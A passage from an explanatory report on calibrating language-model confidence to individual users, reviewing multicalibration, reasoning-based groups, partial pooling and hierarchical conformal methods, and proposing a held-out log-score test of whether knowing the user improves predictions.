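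Manggala and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any distribution of questions. To keep the error in every bin below 0.1, the method needs about 300 to 500 labels per bin, depending on the size of the whole data set. Keeping the error below 0.15 takes about 250 labels per bin if the grading is perfect, but more than 1,000 if the grader's success rates can be off by 0.1.

#### Overlapping groups

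Multicalibration, defined earlier, allows a question to belong to several groups at once. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to four small open models and six question sets in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups either by clustering similar prompts or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was ambiguous or concerned mathematics. The starting score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

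The basic patching algorithm overfits, because it may correct a set of answers so small that its observed accuracy is mostly noise. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes. They patched all answers above or below a given confidence instead of only those at one value, they used a curve for each patch instead of a constant, and they stopped patching once the error on separate validation data no longer fell. The table gives the mean Brier score over the four models.

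| Question set | Raw score | One curve for all answers | Basic patching by group | Improved patching by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

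Most of the improvement comes from the single curve, which ignores groups. The improved algorithm lowers the score by at most another 0.004, and the basic version does worse than the single curve on every question set. Groups matter more within particular topics. On security questions in MMLU, the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.149 to 0.038 with the single curve and to 0.024 with groups, which is still a typical gap of about 15 percentage points.

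Detommaso and colleagues mention that groups could be based on information about the user, provided that it is available when the system answers. They don't test this. In principle every user could be a group, but the sets to patch would then be about as small as those that made the basic algorithm overfit.

#### Groups from the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning text can reveal differences between questions on the same topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had a language model answer diagnostic questions about Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step. Each diagnostic question defined a group.

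Computer security again provides an example. After calibration by topic, answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 looked fine, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, accuracy was 50.0%, and otherwise it was 90.6%. The percentages imply only 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second, so the exact gap is uncertain. The Brier scores on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in the fitting, show that the pattern is more general:

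| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone were also more useful than topic groups alone. The experiment covers one fairly small model. Fedorova and colleagues caution that a predictor needs labelled data that represent the questions it will be used on.

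None of this requires information about the user. For the tax question, a company could add a diagnostic question about whether the reasoning mentions that the country is unspecified, then lower the confidence when it does. The person in Leeds and the person in Chicago would both get the lower confidence.

### Demographic groups and very few labels

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, applied partial pooling to groups of people, such as men and women. They studied ordinary classifiers, which predict outcomes such as income, and not language models. Each group has its own curve for converting a raw score $s$ into a probability:

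$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c-a\log s+b\log(1-s)}}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the curve leaves the score unchanged. The method assumes that the groups' values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from shared distributions, so a group with few labels gets a curve close to the typical one. It then uses the curves to estimate the classifier's accuracy on people with no recorded outcome. Ji and colleagues report that these estimates have consistently smaller errors than estimates from labelled cases alone.

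In their simulation, one group makes up 20% of the population, and 20% of each group are positive cases. The classifier detects 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. Estimating this 5-point difference to within 1 point by direct comparison takes at least 96,000 labelled people, because only one person in 25 is a positive case from the smaller group.

A company could use a user's ungraded answers in the same way. The model's confidence in those answers would show whether the person mostly asks easy or hard questions, but only graded answers could show that the confidences are wrong for that person. With thousands of users, the company could estimate how much users vary and set the amount of pooling accordingly, whereas two demographic groups provide so little information about how much groups vary in general that the prior largely determines the amount of pooling.

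#### How many labels does a correction need?

A correction can work with far fewer than 246 labels if it has only one number to estimate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options supplied by the caller. They divided 1,065 synthetic questions into buckets by type and number of options. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073, but the average over buckets was 0.143. The model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall figure.

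They corrected each bucket with a temperature, a single number that divides the model's raw scores to make its probabilities more or less extreme. Ten labelled questions per bucket lowered the average error to 0.089, close to the 0.073 reached with all the data. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step curve) needed about 20, 40 and 80 labels per bucket to do comparably well. Using one temperature for all buckets raised the overall error to 0.173 because the buckets needed opposite corrections.

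Ten labels per user would be practical, but the result may not apply to individual users. The buckets had large errors that a temperature could fix, and language models wrote both the questions and the labels. When Khan and Misri left out one evaluation set and fitted on the others, the average error was 0.099. Ten labels may be enough for a correction that helps on average, but not enough to show that it worked for a particular bucket. Even a perfectly calibrated bucket of 25 questions can have an ECE as high as 0.20 by chance.

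### Conformal methods for repeated observations

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible values with a guaranteed coverage rate. The ordinary version assumes that all cases are exchangeable, which fails when several come from the same person. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts the method by giving each person the same total weight. With 99 people in the calibration data, each gets a weight of 1/100, shared equally among their cases, so somebody with 500 refunds counts no more than somebody with five. The remaining 1/100 goes to the new person, whose unknown errors are treated as infinitely large. For a target of 90%, coverage of a new person's first case is between 90% and 92%, provided that no two errors are exactly equal.

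That guarantee averages over people. For repeated measurements under the same conditions, Lee and colleagues offer a stronger one, second-moment coverage, which limits the average square of the miss rate. Suppose one method misses 10% of the time for everybody, while another always misses for one person in ten and never for the rest. Both miss 10% of cases, but the average square is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Limiting the average square therefore limits how much the misses can be concentrated on a few people. The resulting intervals are wider, especially when the underlying model is poor.

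The method still can't use early results from the new user. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to include them. If the new user has ten cases, the new method picks a random "donor" among the earlier users with more than ten cases and treats the new user as if they would eventually have as many cases as the donor. This makes the new user comparable with the others. Half of the ten cases then adjust the prediction to this user, and the other half help set the width of the interval.

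The 90% guarantee now applies to the next case from a partly known user, but it still holds only on average over users. These methods produce sets of values rather than a probability that an answer is correct. They are most useful here because their assumptions are explicit: users are exchangeable, the number of cases from a user is unrelated to how that user's cases are distributed, and each user's cases come from one unchanging distribution.

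### The closest studies of individual users

A brief literature search found no study that fits a language model's confidence to individual users and tests whether it is calibrated for them, though one may exist. The closest result is a small experiment in *CORDIAL*, by Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), which concerns people who wrote reviews rather than people using a model. Language models read product reviews and estimated how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer had given. One reviewer can write "does the job" and give three stars while another writes the same words and gives five, so the right answer can depend on who wrote the review.

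Wang and colleagues first calibrated the estimates for everyone with 1,000 labelled reviews. Then, for 400 repeat reviewers in each of three product categories, they shifted each person's whole distribution up or down the scale by an amount fitted to their earlier reviews. A penalty pulled the shift towards zero, as in partial pooling. Once a reviewer had at least 11 earlier reviews, the shift improved the average log score by 0.100, 0.046 and 0.044 nats in the three categories. The log score is the natural logarithm, in nats, of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the probability of the true rating rose by about 5% to 11%. A similar shift gained 0.048 nats on transcripts of people speaking in videos.

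This is good evidence that a dozen outcomes can support a useful correction for one person. It is weaker evidence that the text lacked the information, because the main model had only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might have detected that some reviewers are sparing with praise. The task also differs from judging a model's answers to a user.

Other studies adjust predictions to a user but measure something besides correctness. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes shifting a model's satisfaction scores to match the user's past average. This corrects for people who always rate harshly, but it would also hide a real decline in answer quality. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters predicted people's next "like" with 53.6% accuracy, while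 a simple baseline using each person's past behaviour reached 59.0%. A test of per-user calibration should include a similarly simple baseline.

### What calibration for each user would require

The company would need to grade each answer by what the user meant and needed, not by a shared answer key. Asking users whether they were satisfied wouldn't be enough, because people can be pleased with a wrong answer.

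A per-user version would also need people's consent to store outcomes with their questions, which may concern their health or money, and an identifier that stays with one person. Suppose a parent and a child share an account equally, and the model is right 90% of the time for the parent and 60% for the child. The account's accuracy is 75%, which is off by 15 points for both. People who refuse consent have no record of their own, so their estimate is the average of those who agreed, which may not suit them.

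Selective feedback is harder to fix. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time for two users. One reports 10% of answers whether they are right or wrong, and the observed accuracy is 80%. The other reports 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the observed accuracy is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.30} = 0.40$$

More reports from the second user would make this figure more precise without making it more accurate. Confidence also affects which outcomes the company sees. A user who checks only answers with confidence below 0.75 leaves the company with no checked outcomes at 0.9, where overconfidence would do the most damage. Some errors also surface too late to help, as when the person in Leeds learns the right date only after missing it. The best remedy is to choose answers at random and have somebody grade them, whatever the user reports. This costs money,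 and the grader has to find out what the user meant.

Partial pooling assumes that users are similar enough for the average to be a sensible starting point for each of them. It works badly when users fall into distinct types. In the earlier two-country example, the answer is right 95% of the time for 70% of users and never for the other 30%, which is 66.5% overall. With a weight of 20, one wrong answer lowers a user's estimate only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.63. A prior that included the two types would lower it to 0.10, because about 90% of wrong answers go to users in country B. But the company would have to know about the types to use such a prior, and then it could simply ask users for their country.

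If users who get bad answers give up early, the heavy users who supply most of the data will have better results than a typical new user. This would violate Mallick and colleagues' assumption that the number of cases is unrelated to how the cases behave.

A per-user correction requires the user's habits and the model to stay much the same while the company collects outcomes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the way people used ChatGPT changed considerably over 20 months. Discarding old outcomes keeps the estimate current but leaves less data. A new model version may also need a new correction. For example, if a user asks mostly about tax and the model often gets tax questions wrong, the correction will lower the model's confidence for that user. If an update then fixes the tax answers, the old correction will make the confidence too low.

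Finally, the company must test the corrections on answers that it didn't use to fit them. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time for every user, and the company replaces a flat confidence of 0.80 with each user's own accuracy over 20 answers. On those 20 answers, the average Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.152, even though the users don't differ. On new answers, it worsens from 0.160 to 0.168.

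### Testing whether the user matters

If these requirements are met, one comparison shows whether identifying the user is worthwhile: does adding the user improve the log score on held-out answers, over the best predictor that has the full input? The test has five steps:

1. Grade a random sample of answers from many users, each by what the user meant.
2. Divide the sample by date, so that later answers test what the predictors learned from earlier ones.
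3. Train the best available predictor of correctness from the full input, the model's reasoning and its answer.
4. Train another that also receives the user's identity and earlier outcomes, with partial pooling.
5. Compare the average log scores on the later answers.

Suppose the input alone gives a confidence of 0.80 and the user's record changes it to 0.69. If the answer is right, the change lowers the log score by 0.15 nats, and if it is wrong, the change raises the score by 0.44. If the true rate of correct answers is 0.69, the change gains 0.034 nats per answer on average. If the true rate is 0.80, it loses 0.031, so personalization that follows noise in the user's record is penalized.

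Binned calibration error (ECE) is less suitable than the log score or the Brier score for comparing methods that calibrate small groups separately. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) fitted a separate curve to each cluster of similar cases and pulled the curves towards a common one. They show that ECE with fixed bins can rank such methods wrongly even when the log and Brier scores improve, and they recommend choosing between methods by those two scores.

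The gain may be small even if users differ. With an average accuracy of 0.8 and a spread of 9 points between users, knowing each user's exact rate would add about 0.024 nats per answer. Twenty graded answers per user would capture about half of that, 0.012 nats. It would take about 670 held-out answers for an average gain of this size to be two standard errors above zero, and more if many of them came from the same users. The comparison is therefore feasible across a population long before anyone could verify calibration for a single person.

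A positive result needs a control. The company can randomly reassign user identities across the records and retrain the predictor. If the gain remains, it didn't come from knowing the user. If the gain disappears, identity helps this predictor, though it may only be substituting for something the predictor missed in the text.

A result near zero is also ambiguous, since users may not differ or the records may be too short to show that they do. Repeating the comparison for users with 10, 50 and 200 earlier outcomes would help distinguish the two, because a real difference should show up more clearly as records grow. The ambiguity matters less for deciding whether to collect the data, because if adding the user doesn't improve predictions with the data the company can get, it has no reason to collect them for this purpose.

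### Cheaper remedies

When users differ mainly in what they ask, a finer score for each prompt is more useful than calibrating for each user, and it works even for a new user's first question. For uses that depend on how well the model can handle a question, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating to the model's expected success on that question, averaged over the answers it might give. Reasoning groups can refine the score further once the model has answered. None of these scores can distinguish between two users who mean different things by the same prompt.

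In those cases, the system can ask a question or state its assumption. In the two-country example, suppose the model is 95% accurate once it knows the country. The user loses 20 units by acting on a wrong answer, 5 by checking, which always reveals the right date, and 1 by sending another message. Users check when confidence is below 0.75.

| What the system does | Cost in country A (70% of users) | Cost in country B (30%) | Average cost |
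|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A's date with confidence 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Gives A's date with confidence 0.665 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Gives A's date with accurate confidence for each user | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Asks which country the user means | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Gives A's date and says that it applies to A | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| The same, but half the users in B overlook the remark | 1 | 11 | 4.0 |

Perfect per-user confidence does slightly worse here than asking a single question, because it warns users in country B without giving them the right date. Stating the assumption works best if people read it, but asking is better once more than about 13% of users in B overlook it. This ranking depends on the invented penalties, and asking a question before every answer would soon do more harm than good. An experiment by Sadi and colleagues on questions with a missing subject suggests that current models may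 also need prompting to state an assumption or ask a question.

A system that had enough information to give the person in Leeds a confidence of zero could give them the British date instead. Per-user calibration would be more useful for differences that nobody can describe. Suppose a model's repair instructions keep failing for one customer, and neither the customer nor the company knows why. Asking the customer a question wouldn't help, because nobody knows what to ask, but the system could still use the record of earlier failures to lower its confidence in the next set of instructions.
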